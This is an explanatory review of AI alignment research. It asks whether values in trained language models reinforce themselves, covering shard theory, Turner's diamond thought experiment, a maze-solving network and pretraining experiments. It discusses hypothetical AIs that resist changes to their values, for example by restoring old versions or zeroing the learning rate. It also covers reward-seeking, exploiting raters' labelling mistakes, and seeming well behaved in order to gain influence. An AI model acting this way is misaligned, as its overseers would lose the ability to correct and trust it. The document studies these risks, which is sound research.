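The fine-tuned "wait" model is close to the quirk experiment that Geodesic Research proposed, except that the word may have affected the reward.

The language models that Barzdukas and colleagues built are better suited to the question. They contain a mix of aligned and misaligned policies before RL, so experimenters can choose the starting proportions and let both policies earn the same reward. If the more common policy then gained share on average over many runs, that would be share growth at the level of policies. Showing that a circuit had reinforced itself would also require locating the circuit behind each policy and checking that its weights had changed.

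Averaging over many runs matters because identical models can end up very different by chance. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B 60 separate times on the same questions about itself and about moral dilemmas, in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. One trained version talked like a Party loyalist, another professed love for the universe, and others wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. The original model always denied having feelings, but many trained versions claimed to have them.

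Before training, the model made no such claims in the test, so their original frequency would have been useless for predicting this result. The claims are hard to interpret because many of the trained versions answered yes to almost any question. Zhong also calls the work mostly a toy project. It doesn't test equal reward either, because the rewards could change along with the model giving them. These changes may be why the runs diverged so much. If a model happens to rate an odd answer highly, it will give more answers like it, and its later ratings may then favour them even more.

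Outside such experiments, the reward normally comes from a fixed check, and training lasts far longer. Each sycophancy run learned from 12,800 responses. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes RL on a model with 501 billion parameters that generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, almost 8,000 times as many. The model's capabilities kept improving as Reflection increased the amount of RL, with no sign of levelling off, so the reward evidently still differed between better and worse attempts. In the softmax example, selection by reward accounts for most of a trait's growth under those conditions. A run that long also gives rare behaviours many more chances to succeed, so a habit too rare to spread in a 100-update experiment could still do so in a longer run.

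## Do self-preserving values follow from shard theory's mechanism?

Self-preserving values do not follow from shard theory's basic mechanism alone. In the simplest model of that mechanism, reward strengthens every active shard that supported the rewarded action, so a dominant shard gains no more than an equally active new one. Deriving self-preserving values requires further assumptions, such as that training also changes how readily each shard activates, or that the agent influences which situations it learns from. These assumptions are plausible, but the main experiment on shards examined a network after training and so did not test them.

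### How reward is supposed to build values

Pope and Turner first developed shard theory for people. In CHAI's example, someone sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. This creates a shard that influences the person's choices in similar situations.

Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, illustrates the process with a newborn who moves at random until a lollipop lands on its tongue. The sugar activates an inborn reward circuit, which strengthens whatever computations were recently active. One of these makes the baby reach for red discs, so the baby is more likely to reach for the next red lollipop, and the next reward strengthens that computation again. If crying brings a lollipop into view, the reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching, and the two begin to work in sequence. Udell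 calls these simple pieces subshards and expects a typical shard to contain many of them.

So far, reward selects which behaviors last. The sugar also reinforces random twitches that came just before it, but Udell doesn't expect that reinforcement to keep building, because the twitches lead to punishment as often as to reward. Reaching for red discs lasts because it keeps producing sugar.

The inborn circuit in this account assigns credit by timing, whereas backpropagation assigns it by how much each computation contributed to the output. Pope nevertheless considers the two kinds of learning very similar. On the podcast AXRP in 2023, he described human learning as basically driven by reward signals and minimising a loss. But Udell notes that people get better with age at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes. A crude inborn rule can't explain this improvement.

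Shards can act to preserve themselves once they are sophisticated enough to take future rewards into account. In Udell's example, someone turns down a prestigious law school because going there would strengthen a selfish streak they dislike. Udell attributes the decision to the person's other shards, which together still control behaviour and steer away from rewards that would strengthen the selfish shard. He gives the same explanation for why most people avoid heroin even though they know how rewarding it would be.

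### The diamond story

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) applies these ideas to an AI in enough detail to check each step. Turner describes an imaginary training run that produces an AI that values diamonds and keeps valuing them as it becomes more capable. He made up many of the details and doesn't consider this the most likely route to advanced AI, but he expected the general plan to work with sensible design choices.

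The AI first learns about the world by predicting data and by imitating people, some of whom walk toward diamonds. It therefore has a concept of a diamond before it receives any reward. RL then rewards it for approaching diamonds and penalises it for approaching other things, such as a sapphire, a shiny white object or five chairs. Turner expects this training to produce the first version of the diamond shard, a rule like "if a diamond is near, approach it", because the AI's existing concept of a diamond separates the rewarded approaches from the penalised ones.

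The tasks then get harder, from walking to a diamond to playing simulated chess and solving difficult mazes, and each success ends with a diamond and a reward. The AI also develops weaker shards for games, human approval and reward itself. Turner argues that training strengthens the diamond shard most overall, because a diamond is present every time the AI is rewarded.

The AI keeps learning new concepts, some of them alien to people, and one of these might replace the diamond concept as the basis for its decisions. Turner argues that the diamond concept "gradient starves" such replacements, giving it what he calls "job security". The diamond shard already obtains the reward, so training puts little pressure on the AI to act exclusively on something else.

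Eventually the AI understands its own training. It predicts that changing its values would lead to fewer diamonds, so it rejects plans that would change them. Turner imagines it restoring an earlier version of itself if its values drift, or temporarily setting the learning rate to zero to cancel an unwanted update. Finally, the shards resolve their conflicts through a "values handshake", a bargain that merges them into one stable set of preferences.

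The story describes a passive and an active route to self-preservation. On the passive route, ordinary gradient updates protect the diamond shard, and the AI doesn't need to understand how training works. On the active route, the AI foresees harmful updates and prevents them, which could preserve even a value that training would otherwise weaken. One reader suspected that the passive route might fail, leaving only the AI's wish to keep its diamond concept to stop more effective alien concepts from taking over. The shard would then have to survive unprotected until the AI was capable enough to defend it.

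### A model with additive bids

Turner describes active shards as bidding for actions. In the simplest version, shard *k* has an activation *xₖ*, which measures how strongly the situation triggers it, and a weight *wₖ*, which measures how hard it then pushes toward a particular action. The bids add up to the action's logit,

*z* = Σ *wₖxₖ*,

and if the only alternative is not to act, the AI takes the action with probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). Each time it does, the policy gradient changes the shard's weight by

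Δ*wₖ* = *η* × *A* × (1 − *p*) × *xₖ*,

where *η* is the learning rate and *A* the action's advantage. The shard's own weight affects this update only through *p*, which is the same for every shard. Credit therefore follows activation, not existing influence.

Suppose the diamond shard has a weight of 2, a newer shard based on an alien concept has a weight of 0.2, and a nearby diamond gives both an activation of 1. The logit for approaching is 2.2, so the AI approaches the diamond 90% of the time. If approaching earns a reward of 1 and staying away earns 0, the average reward is 0.9 and an approach has an advantage of 0.1. With a learning rate of 1, an approach raises both weights by 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The diamond shard's share of the total weight falls slightly, from 90.9% to 90.5%.

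Another reader of Turner's story objected to the passive route on the same grounds. The reader argued that each step of gradient descent strengthens all of a neuron's inputs that would have contributed to the desired result, so it is unclear why training would develop only the successful shard rather than all the relevant ones.

Turner's reason for expecting the diamond shard to gain most is also about activation. If the diamond shard is active in ten kinds of task and a chess shard in only one, the diamond shard gets updates from ten times as many kinds of task. The shared pathway in the neural race had the same kind of advantage because it served more tasks. An alien concept active in the same ten kinds of task would gain just as much, so this argument fails the equal-usefulness test.

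The model does support the claim about starvation in a limited sense, because the established shard greatly delays its rival but does not increase its own share. A strong shard raises both the probability of the action and the average reward, which shrinks the updates for every shard, including its own. Averaged over many attempts, each weight in the example grows at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)*xₖ*. The diamond shard would take about 11 units of time to grow from 0 to 2 by itself. The alien shard, starting at 0.2 beside it, needs about 109 units to reach half of the diamond shard's weight.

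This delay lasts only as long as the diamond shard keeps succeeding. When the AI moves on to a harder maze, it fails more often, and the updates for every active shard become larger again. So the tasks meant to make the AI more capable also give rival shards new opportunities to grow.

Punishment can remove an established shard. Suppose an AI has a shard for approaching anything shiny, with a weight of 2, and a diamond shard with a weight of only 0.2. It now meets diamonds and sapphires equally often, and receives a reward of 1 for approaching a diamond and −1 for approaching a sapphire. The shiny-object shard is active in both cases, so penalties offset its rewards, while the diamond shard is active only when approaching is rewarded. At first, the shiny-object shard's weight falls by about 0.008 per unit of time and the diamond shard's rises by about 0.045. The diamond shard overtakes the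 shiny-object shard within about 30 units.

### Assumptions that would restore the claim

The additive model keeps the activations fixed, but in a real network, training also adjusts the weights that determine when a shard activates. The gradient on a shard's activation is

*A* × (1 − *p*) × *wₖ*,

which does depend on the shard's existing weight. In the first example, the diamond shard gets a push toward stronger activation that is ten times as large as the alien shard's. Turner describes a similar effect when he writes that training broadens the range of situations that activate the diamond shard.

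If a shard's influence is the product of two equal weights, one for activation and one for the bid, it behaves like the two-weight chains. Its growth compounds, but the ratio between the diamond and alien shards stays at 10:1. With three multiplied weights, the diamond shard would at first grow about 21.5 times as fast as the alien one, and its share of the influence would rise. Depth can therefore restore the passive route if the network's features change enough during training.

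The reader who questioned the single step also doubted that last condition. Larger networks are closer to the lazy regime, so early events might matter less in them, though they also usually train on more data. The reader also suggested that successful shards might take over parts of unsuccessful ones. A larger shard would then have more connections through which to recruit others, so its growth would compound.

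Competition for control could have the same result as depth. If only one shard determines each action, as in Geodesic's model of motives, the shard that gets control more often gains share over an equally rewarded rival. If shards instead add up their bids, they all receive credit for the same action. Shard theory doesn't specify which arrangement real networks use.

The AI can also influence its own training data. Suppose its diamond shard has weight 2 and its puzzle shard has weight 1, and it can enter a room with a diamond or a room with a puzzle. If the probability of each choice is a logistic function of the difference in weights, the AI picks the diamond room 73% of the time. If a success in either room strengthens that room's shard by the same amount, the diamond shard gets 73% of the gains. Its share of the total weight therefore grows from the current two thirds, even though the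 AI doesn't represent the effect of its choices on its values.

On AXRP, Pope defined a value in a way that suggests a less obvious form of this feedback. He distinguished a tendency to think of certain plans from a preference among plans already thought of. For example, people asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building think of firefighters rescuing her, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. If a value affects which plans an agent thinks of, it also affects which plans the agent tries and can be rewarded for.

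This feedback depends on how much an AI's behavior can affect what it trains on. Turner's AI trains in a continuous environment with no resets, so its past decisions affect what it encounters next. A language model that trains on a fixed set of problems can influence which answers it learns from, but not which problems it gets.

### Would the right values gain the advantage?

Even if established shards protect themselves, they might not be the ones the developers wanted. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in October 2022 that simple training with diamonds would produce only an unintelligent robot that steers toward diamonds. The harder tasks needed to make it intelligent would reward other things, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently, and these could become goals in their own right.

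Turner's story allows for additional shards as long as the diamond shard is powerful. He argues that it would be powerful because it contributes to every reward event. But a shard for understanding the world might also contribute to every reward event, and in the additive model both shards would then grow.

Soares also expected the AI to value things that accompanied diamonds during training, such as glitter, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to a diamond. Penalties for approaching sapphires would weaken a preference for glitter but not one for closeness to diamonds, which the training rewards. Turner's own list of final subshards includes being near diamonds and seeing them. He hoped the subshard for acquiring diamonds would dominate, partly because the AI would also train on gambles where it was rewarded for choosing a 50% chance of five diamonds and penalized for choosing a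 guaranteed two.

Soares's last objection concerns the active route. An AI that reflects on its values has to resolve the conflicts between them, and it might not resolve them in favor of the strongest value. His example is a person who greatly enjoys mocking an opposing group but feels slightly uneasy about it. After reflection, the unease might win out. So even if a value had a large share of influence after training, the AI might not choose to preserve it.

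In a comment on his story, Turner guessed that each shard's influence on the final bargain would be roughly proportional to its strength, once the shard was strong enough to count. He also listed as an open question how the diamond shard could keep other shards from removing it. Neither side tested its view of reflection.

### A shard that tracks the labels

The alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a different problem. The people rewarding the AI will make mistakes, such as rewarding it for approaching a convincing fake diamond. A shard that tracked what people would reward would then predict reward more accurately than one that tracked real diamonds, so training should favour it.

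Suppose that in the additive model, an established diamond shard has a weight of 3 and its rival, the label shard, starts at 0. Nine tenths of the rewarded objects are real diamonds, which activate both shards, and the rest are fakes, which activate only the label shard. The AI already approaches 95% of the real diamonds, so each one supplies little gradient, but it approaches only half of the fakes. The fakes therefore provide about 38% of the label shard's growth, which makes the label shard grow about 1.6 times as fast as the diamond shard. The diamond shard's head start delays the label shard but doesn't stop it, because the diamond shard can't correct the AI's errors on fakes.

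Turner replied that the label shard might not exist early enough. He imagined only 50 to 1,000 labelled trials at the start of RL, when the AI would already have a concept of diamonds but would never have encountered the labelling process. Wentworth answered that the AI wouldn't need to understand the whole process, since a simple pattern in the mistakes would be enough. "Diamonds and fakes that fool most people" is a useful concept anyway, because people use both in jewellery.

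Pope expected training to produce many shards with slightly different interpretations of what a diamond is, instead of replacing the diamond shard with a label shard. Wentworth doubted that this would help, because if most of the shards shared the same flaw, they could still control the AI's behaviour together.

Another commenter pointed out that the outcome could depend on the order of events. If the AI notices the labelling mistakes and exploits them before it cares about preserving its values, the label shard could grow and take over. If it already wants to remain an AI that values diamonds, it might not exploit the mistakes, to avoid strengthening the label shard. Wentworth thought that controlling one's own reinforcement was an advanced ability that would come too late. Someone replied that it might be easy in this case, because the AI would mostly have to keep doing what it was already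 doing.

### The missing mathematics

Disputes like this are hard to settle because shard theory has no agreed definition of a shard precise enough to identify one in a network's weights, and no equation for how shards grow. In their exchange, Wentworth and Turner could not agree even on the general form of such an equation. Wentworth expected a shard's weight to grow exponentially with the amount of information it correctly predicted, while Turner thought the effect of labelling mistakes might be roughly proportional to how common they were.

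Both forms seem possible in the simple models. Let a shard's accumulated credit be the sum of *η* × *A* × (1 − *p*) × *xₖ* over training. If training changes only the bid's weight, each extra unit of credit adds one unit to the shard's strength. If the strength is instead the product of two equal weights, each extra unit multiplies it by *e*², or about 7.4, as long as the steps are small. The second case is close to what Wentworth expected, and Turner acknowledged that it would leave far fewer shards in control.

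Shard theory also lacks a detailed account of how shards become capable of the active route. One commenter complained that the theory starts with simple reflexes and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, but leaves out what happens in between. Turner agreed that a substantial gap remained. Udell wrote that the whole programme would probably not work out.

### The maze-solving network

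The main experiment on shards looked for them inside a trained network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that moves a mouse through mazes. During training, cheese was always in the top-right region, and the network learned to reach it in almost every maze. The researchers then placed the cheese elsewhere to see whether the mouse would go to the cheese or to the top right.

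The study analysed 10,000 mazes in which the two paths separated. According to its blog version, the mouse reached the cheese in 69.1% of the mazes set aside for testing, so always predicting "cheese" would have been right that often. A statistical model using four distances predicted the mouse's choice with 83.3% accuracy. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was near the top right, where it had been during training.

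The straight-line distance to the cheese also mattered, even after the researchers accounted for path length. They had predicted this from shard theory, reasoning that cheese that looks closer activates the cheese shard more strongly. Contrary to their expectations, though, being farther from the top-right corner at the fork made the mouse more likely to choose the cheese, after they controlled for the other distances.

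The team also found eleven channels, or grids of activations inside the network, that tracked the position of the cheese. They could often make the mouse go to a chosen place in the maze by changing a single number in one of these channels, though this worked less reliably outside the upper right. In another test, they recorded how the activations differed with and without cheese and subtracted the difference, after which the mouse mostly ignored the cheese.

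These interventions show that the channels help cause cheese-seeking, but not that they contain the motivation for it. Adding the difference had little effect, and subtracting it usually worked in another maze only if the cheese was in a similar place. The same results would occur if the channels only encoded the cheese's location and later parts of the network determined the response to it.

The experiment supports the idea that a network can have several goals that depend on context. The researchers first thought of the network as having a cheese shard and a top-right shard, but later concluded that its goals were richer than a combination of those two. The experiment provides little evidence about competition during training, because the researchers examined only the finished network. They did not measure whether either tendency had grown because it was already strong, or whether one had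 reduced the gradient the other received.

The mouse's tendencies to head for the top right and to respond to the cheese were both still present after training, so neither had completely displaced the other. But training could reward both, because heading for the top right brought the mouse close to the cheese, and responding to the cheese helped it find the exact square.

A later study suggests that goals need not have separate circuits. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, based on a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examined a smaller network that had to collect a blue, a green and a red key in order before reaching a gem. Even in a maze without locks, where it could go straight to any object, it collected the blue key first 93% of the time. The same channels responded to all four objects, but with different average activations. Adding the same constant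 to every activation in a layer made the network go for the green key first up to 94% of the time.

If goals share circuits in this way, a reward for pursuing one goal may also strengthen circuits that serve the others. Those circuits could then persist while the goal they serve changes. The study covered only one environment and mostly one version of the network. The keys were also successive steps in a single task, so values that compete for reward might develop differently.

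## Do values instilled early survive later training?

Values instilled early often survive later training in a weaker form, mainly when the later training doesn't oppose them. Training that directly opposed them has reversed some, and no experiment has yet shown a value growing stronger because it was already strong.

### Three explanations for persistence

Suppose that a model learns to be honest, then trains on maths problems and is still honest afterwards. There are three possible explanations:

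- *Resistance:* the maths training pushed against honesty, but honesty changed less than a weaker version of it would have under the same push.
- *No pressure:* nothing in the maths training depended on honesty, so it stayed as it was.
- *Reinforcement:* the maths training strengthened honesty.

A value instilled early can survive later training because it resists change or because training reinforces it. Only reinforcement can be self-reinforcement, and only if the value grew because it was already strong. Honesty, for example, would not qualify if it grew because honest reasoning led to more right answers. Some models have acted during training in ways that preserved their existing values, which would be one source of resistance.

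### Pretraining on text about AI

The largest controlled experiment is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), from Geodesic Research. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. They trained the baseline model on ordinary web text and another model on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained others on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved well in some models' documents and badly in others'.

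The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor AI loyal to the model's own values. Afterwards, every model went through the same post-training. This was supervised fine-tuning on about two million conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two given answers.

The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option in scenarios that the synthetic documents covered. Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining.

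| Synthetic documents | When the model read them | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 35% |
| None, most AI text removed | – | 31% | 31% |
| Aligned AIs | Throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Aligned AIs | Midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Aligned AIs | Just after midtraining | 1% | 15% |
| Misaligned AIs | Throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misaligned AIs | Midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
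| Misaligned AIs | Just after midtraining | 74% | 46% |

Training on documents about aligned AIs throughout pretraining lowered the rate of misalignment by about 36 percentage points before post-training, and still lowered it by 22 points afterward. It also helped in scenarios the documents didn't cover, where the rate after post-training was 10% with the documents and 29% without them.

But post-training brought the models closer together. Every model that started below 10% became more misaligned, and every model that started above 40% became less so. If post-training had reinforced each model's existing disposition, the differences should have grown. A model at 1% could hardly go lower, but the models trained on text about misaligned AIs improved even though they had plenty of room to get worse.

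One of these models started out worse than the baseline but ended up better, at 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. When models were trained on the same kind of documents later, they ended up worse than the baseline, so the earliest exposure did not have the most lasting effect. With the aligned documents, the model trained on them throughout did best, but it was given about ten times as many as the models that got them late. A reader of the *Alignment Pretraining* announcement proposed a fairer comparison, in which an ordinary pretrained model would get the same number of documents and then the same post-training.

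The effect of the early documents probably persisted largely because later training did little to counter it. The safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with dangerous requests and toxic language, whereas the test scenarios involved deception and power-seeking. The early documents helped less when later training affected a disposition more directly. Fine-tuning a model on risky advice can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to O'Brien, one of the researchers, the aligned documents did not help prevent this. Post-training also removed most of the differences between the models in personality traits such as narcissism.

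The experiment had only one training run per condition and no RL. The prompts also changed slightly between the two measurements. The earlier prompts told the models that they were AI assistants. When the prompts for the post-trained models did the same, the baseline's rate was 41% instead of 35%.

### Midtraining before reasoning training

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested whether such effects last through RL. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and made three versions. They trained the first on 230,000 of Geodesic's documents about aligned AIs, the second on the same number about misaligned AIs, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RL on maths, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

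On Geodesic's multiple-choice scenarios, the three versions still differed in the expected order after RL, though by less than in Geodesic's study. But on broader chat tests of deception, blackmail and sabotage of oversight, the two versions trained on texts about AI scored about the same on most tests. Both did at least as well as the version trained on neither set of texts. When the models acted as agents, for example on impossible coding tasks, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

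The difference on the multiple-choice scenarios may have lasted because rewards for correct maths and code hardly affected it. The chat results are harder to interpret because RL may have erased a difference, or the documents may never have affected these behaviours much. Either way, RL did not amplify the tendencies each version started with. Scores on nearly all the chat tests improved during RL, including those of the version trained on documents about misaligned AIs.

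OpenAI suggests that reading about either kind of AI misbehaviour may have made the subject more salient to the model, which would explain why both sets of documents helped. If so, the two versions of the model differed less in their values than one would expect from the documents.

### How hard does later training push?

Other experiments also suggest that values last mostly when later training does not target them. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, through post-training. They asked each model 550 questions and had another model classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

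Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly. In one model, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, almost entirely within the first tenth of fine-tuning. Further training on standard preference data usually changed the stances much less, although support for climate action rose by up to 27 points.

The stances lasted under standard training because the preference data rarely favored one stance over another, not because the stances were hard to change. The researchers found that the preferred and rejected answers usually took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in style. They therefore created 9,453 pairs of answers with opposing stances. After DPO training that preferred the answers opposed to abortion, the share of opposed answers in one model rose by 90 points. When the preference was reversed, the share of supportive answers rose by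 84 points.

The training method also mattered. Training that model on the same pairs with PPO, an RL method that here included a KL penalty, changed its stance on abortion by about one point. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes. This resistance comes from the penalty, which would protect a weak value as well as a strong one.

Bhatia and colleagues also argue that DPO strengthens a stance more easily if the model already favours it. That would be close to self-reinforcement, but their results are mixed. Before DPO, the models usually gave supportive answers more often than opposing ones. Training toward support had a larger effect than training toward opposition on nine of the 11 topics in one 4-billion-parameter model, but on only five in a 3-billion-parameter model. Some stances also had less room to grow because they were already common.

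In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model first learned compassion for animals from midtraining documents. Later training on coding preserved this value, but training on general helpfulness weakened it considerably, so how well the value survived depended on the kind of training that followed. The paper suggests that helpfulness training interferes because it competes for the same internal representations. These results come from a single model.

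Results from commercial models fit the same pattern. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The released and earlier versions scored about the same on tests of misaligned decisions, refusals and cheating at coding, so later stages such as RL evidently made little net difference to these traits. The comparison doesn't show whether those stages failed to change the traits or weren't designed to, and the researchers caution against applying the result to other models.

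A disposition may also seem more stable after pretraining because there is less training left to change it. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measured which kinds of pressure made models defer to a user. In the OLMo and Tülu 3 models, this pattern was similar from one post-training checkpoint to the next, with scores of 0.65 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints, the scores were typically 0.01 to 0.13. This disposition therefore kept changing until late in training rather than forming early and staying fixed.

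### Training a well-behaved model toward harm

A test of whether a value resists change has to try to change it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI ran such a test in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). They first rewarded a model for beneficial traits such as truthfulness, caution about risks and openness to correction, using examples that made up 5% of its RL data. This model did better than one that received the same amount of ordinary RL on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users, none of which were part of its training.

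The researchers then fine-tuned the model to give false or unsafe medical advice. They did the same to a model that had not yet gone through RL, and measured how far each model's scores fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall without RL | Fall after beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
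| Questions about the model's goals and preferences | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Medical advice got worse in both models, and on the main medical test the decline was almost as large with beneficial-trait RL as without it. The RL made a much bigger difference to behaviour that the harmful examples did not directly target, so it seems to have limited the spread of the harm more than it protected the targeted behaviour.

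These results can't show that the beneficial traits themselves caused the protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the comparison model had received no RL, so a large amount of RL of any kind might make some behaviour harder to change. Their other tests included a model with an equal amount of ordinary RL, and putting that model through the same harmful fine-tuning would help settle the question.

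They did test that model with prompts instead of training. When it was told to act as a bad medical adviser, its average score across five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model with beneficial-trait RL fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both responded about equally well to a prompt that encouraged careful advice. The traits were therefore harder to override with a prompt after beneficial-trait RL, but a prompt doesn't change weights, so this test can't show how well the traits would survive further training.

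### When stronger training makes a value more fragile

In the closest existing experiment to putting equal pressure on strong and weak versions of the same value, the strong versions survived less well. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, fine-tuned copies of two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then trained each copy on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They ran a similar experiment with positive and negative film reviews. The copies trained on more safe answers or positive reviews scored better at first, but their scores fell faster under the opposite training and ended up lower.

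Ji and colleagues call this *rebound*. In their theory, a small amount of new data disturbs what the model learned from each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as alignment training, the new data would disturb what the model learned in alignment training about a thousand times as much as what it learned in pretraining. The theory treats the model as if it had learned from all the data together, so it explains why a disposition learned from a large dataset would last, but not why one learned early would.

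A simpler explanation for part of the faster fall could be that a model that rarely gives unsafe answers makes a larger error on each unsafe training example, and so gets a larger correction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) makes the related argument that the individual examples furthest from the aligned model's predictions do the most to push it back toward its earlier behaviour.

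Whether a strong value looks more resistant to later training than a weak one can depend on how resistance is measured. Let *p* be the probability of a safe answer and *z* its log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Under training on unsafe answers with the usual loss and small steps, *z* falls at the rate *p*. Suppose two copies of a model, neither with any special mechanism for resisting change, start at 98% and 73% safe. After three units of time, they are at 78% and 36%. The stronger copy looks more resistant when judged by *p*, which fell by 20 percentage points compared with 37 for the weaker copy, but less resistant when judged by log-odds, which fell by 2.7 compared with 1.6.

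In this calculation, the stronger copy always stays ahead because both copies follow the same path from different starting points. So the larger correction can't explain why the copies with more safe training ended up lower in the experiment. Something else about those copies must have changed, and rebound is one possibility. In further tests, the effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining, which also fits the paper's theory.

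They also tested resistance more directly, by training an early checkpoint on a later one's answers and the later checkpoint on the early one's. The loss was lower for the later checkpoint, which was being trained back toward its earlier behaviour. This is weaker evidence, because the two sets of answers differed and the early checkpoint's may have been easier to predict.

### When a judge chooses the training data

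Values can change much faster when a model trains on its own answers. *Value Dynamics* describes a five-week project that tracked two values, a preference for risky gambles and a tendency to write insecure code, in models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning a model to have one of these values, the experimenter trained it in repeated rounds. In each round, the model wrote six answers to each prompt, a judge kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The judge was often the model as it was before fine-tuning.

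Two measurements from the first round predicted most of what followed. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the value among the six answers, and *agreement* is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. The predicted change in one round is

change in value = spread × agreement.

Suppose three of the six answers choose the risky gamble. The value and the spread are then both 0.5. If agreement is 0.4, the answers the judge keeps should average 0.7, and training should move the model to about that level. The formula needs no further constant because the best two of six normally distributed scores average roughly one standard deviation above the mean.

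Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from only the first-round measurements, predicted the final value with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1. Assuming that the value would stay the same gave an error of 0.431, so these values were far from stable.

In this experiment, later training clearly reinforced some values, but the judge's preferences determined which ones. Even after the model's taste for risk had risen almost to the top of the scale in one run, it fell when the experimenter replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answers.

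A strong value also grows more slowly under this rule. When five of the six answers are risky, the spread is only 0.37, and an agreement of 0.4 would add 0.15 instead of 0.2. When all six are risky, the spread is zero and the judge can't change the value. In another run, a value was stuck this way until the experimenter restored the spread by adding answers from the original model.

Self-reinforcement would require the judge's agreement to rise as the value became stronger. This could happen if the model judged its own answers, as in Zhong's self-reward experiment. Agreement drifted in some runs because it depends on the answers available, and this drift caused most of the remaining error. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, the value rose in some and fell in others. The experiment did not test whether a stronger starting value makes agreement drift in its favour.

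### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would instill the same value at different strengths in copies of one model, so that one copy shows it in 80% of its answers and another in 20%. Both copies would need the same total amount of training, to avoid the problem with the comparison model in OpenAI's harmful fine-tuning test. Each copy would then go through several kinds of later training.

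The first would follow Geodesic Research's proposed quirk experiment, with the value in place of the quirk. If the value stayed at 80% in one copy and 20% in the other, training put no pressure on it. If it rose in both copies, training favoured it for some other reason, such as a side effect of learning the task. If the value reinforces itself, it should rise in the 80% copy and fall in the 20% copy, on average over many runs.

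A second kind of training would push against the value. On the same examples, the copy with the stronger value would make larger errors and get larger corrections, so the experimenters would have to measure how far each copy's log-odds moved for a given amount of correction. If the stronger copy moved less, that would be resistance.

Training each copy on the other's answers as well as its own would help show the source of any self-reinforcement. If the gap widened only when the copies learned from their own answers, the stronger value would have gained by supplying more of the training data. If the gap also widened when both copies learned from the same fixed answers, the cause would more likely be in the weights, as it is in the chains of three or more multiplied weights.

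Geodesic Research is preparing to test part of this. It plans to give large open models different kinds of midtraining and early fine-tuning, then train them with the kind of RL developers use to build agents. Most of this work uses Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model. The researchers want to learn whether a good starting point keeps a model from trying misaligned strategies during RL, and whether the model resists learning them when training rewards them. The results would distinguish values that last because the model never tries the alternative from values that last even when training rewards it.

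## Would this process favour influence-seeking values?

Self-reinforcement alone would not favour influence-seeking values, because it strengthens whatever is already common, whether that is a drive for power or a habit of writing short paragraphs. A better reason to expect such values is that a motive useful in many tasks can earn reward in all of them. There is some evidence that one broad motive, seeking reward, grew during the training of a large language model, but seeking reward is not the same as seeking power.

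### Two kinds of influence

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that some patterns, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, try to expand their own influence, and that they tend to succeed unless something competes with them or suppresses them. Machine learning searches through huge numbers of policies and keeps the ones that score well. Christiano argues that an AI that wanted influence would score well, because doing well in training is a good way to get influence.

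Christiano means influence over the world, such as money or control of institutions, whereas the growth laws in the earlier sections describe a circuit's influence over a network's outputs. A circuit that closes brackets in computer code may determine thousands of outputs a day without giving the AI control over anything.

He expects influence-seeking AIs to spread because they behave in ways that get them selected, so his argument doesn't depend on how gradient descent treats strong circuits either. He thinks the same could happen in an economy of many interacting AIs. Removing them could be hard for a similar reason. If developers give more influence to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best strategy for getting influence. This resembles the active route in Turner's diamond story, where the AI protects its values through its actions.

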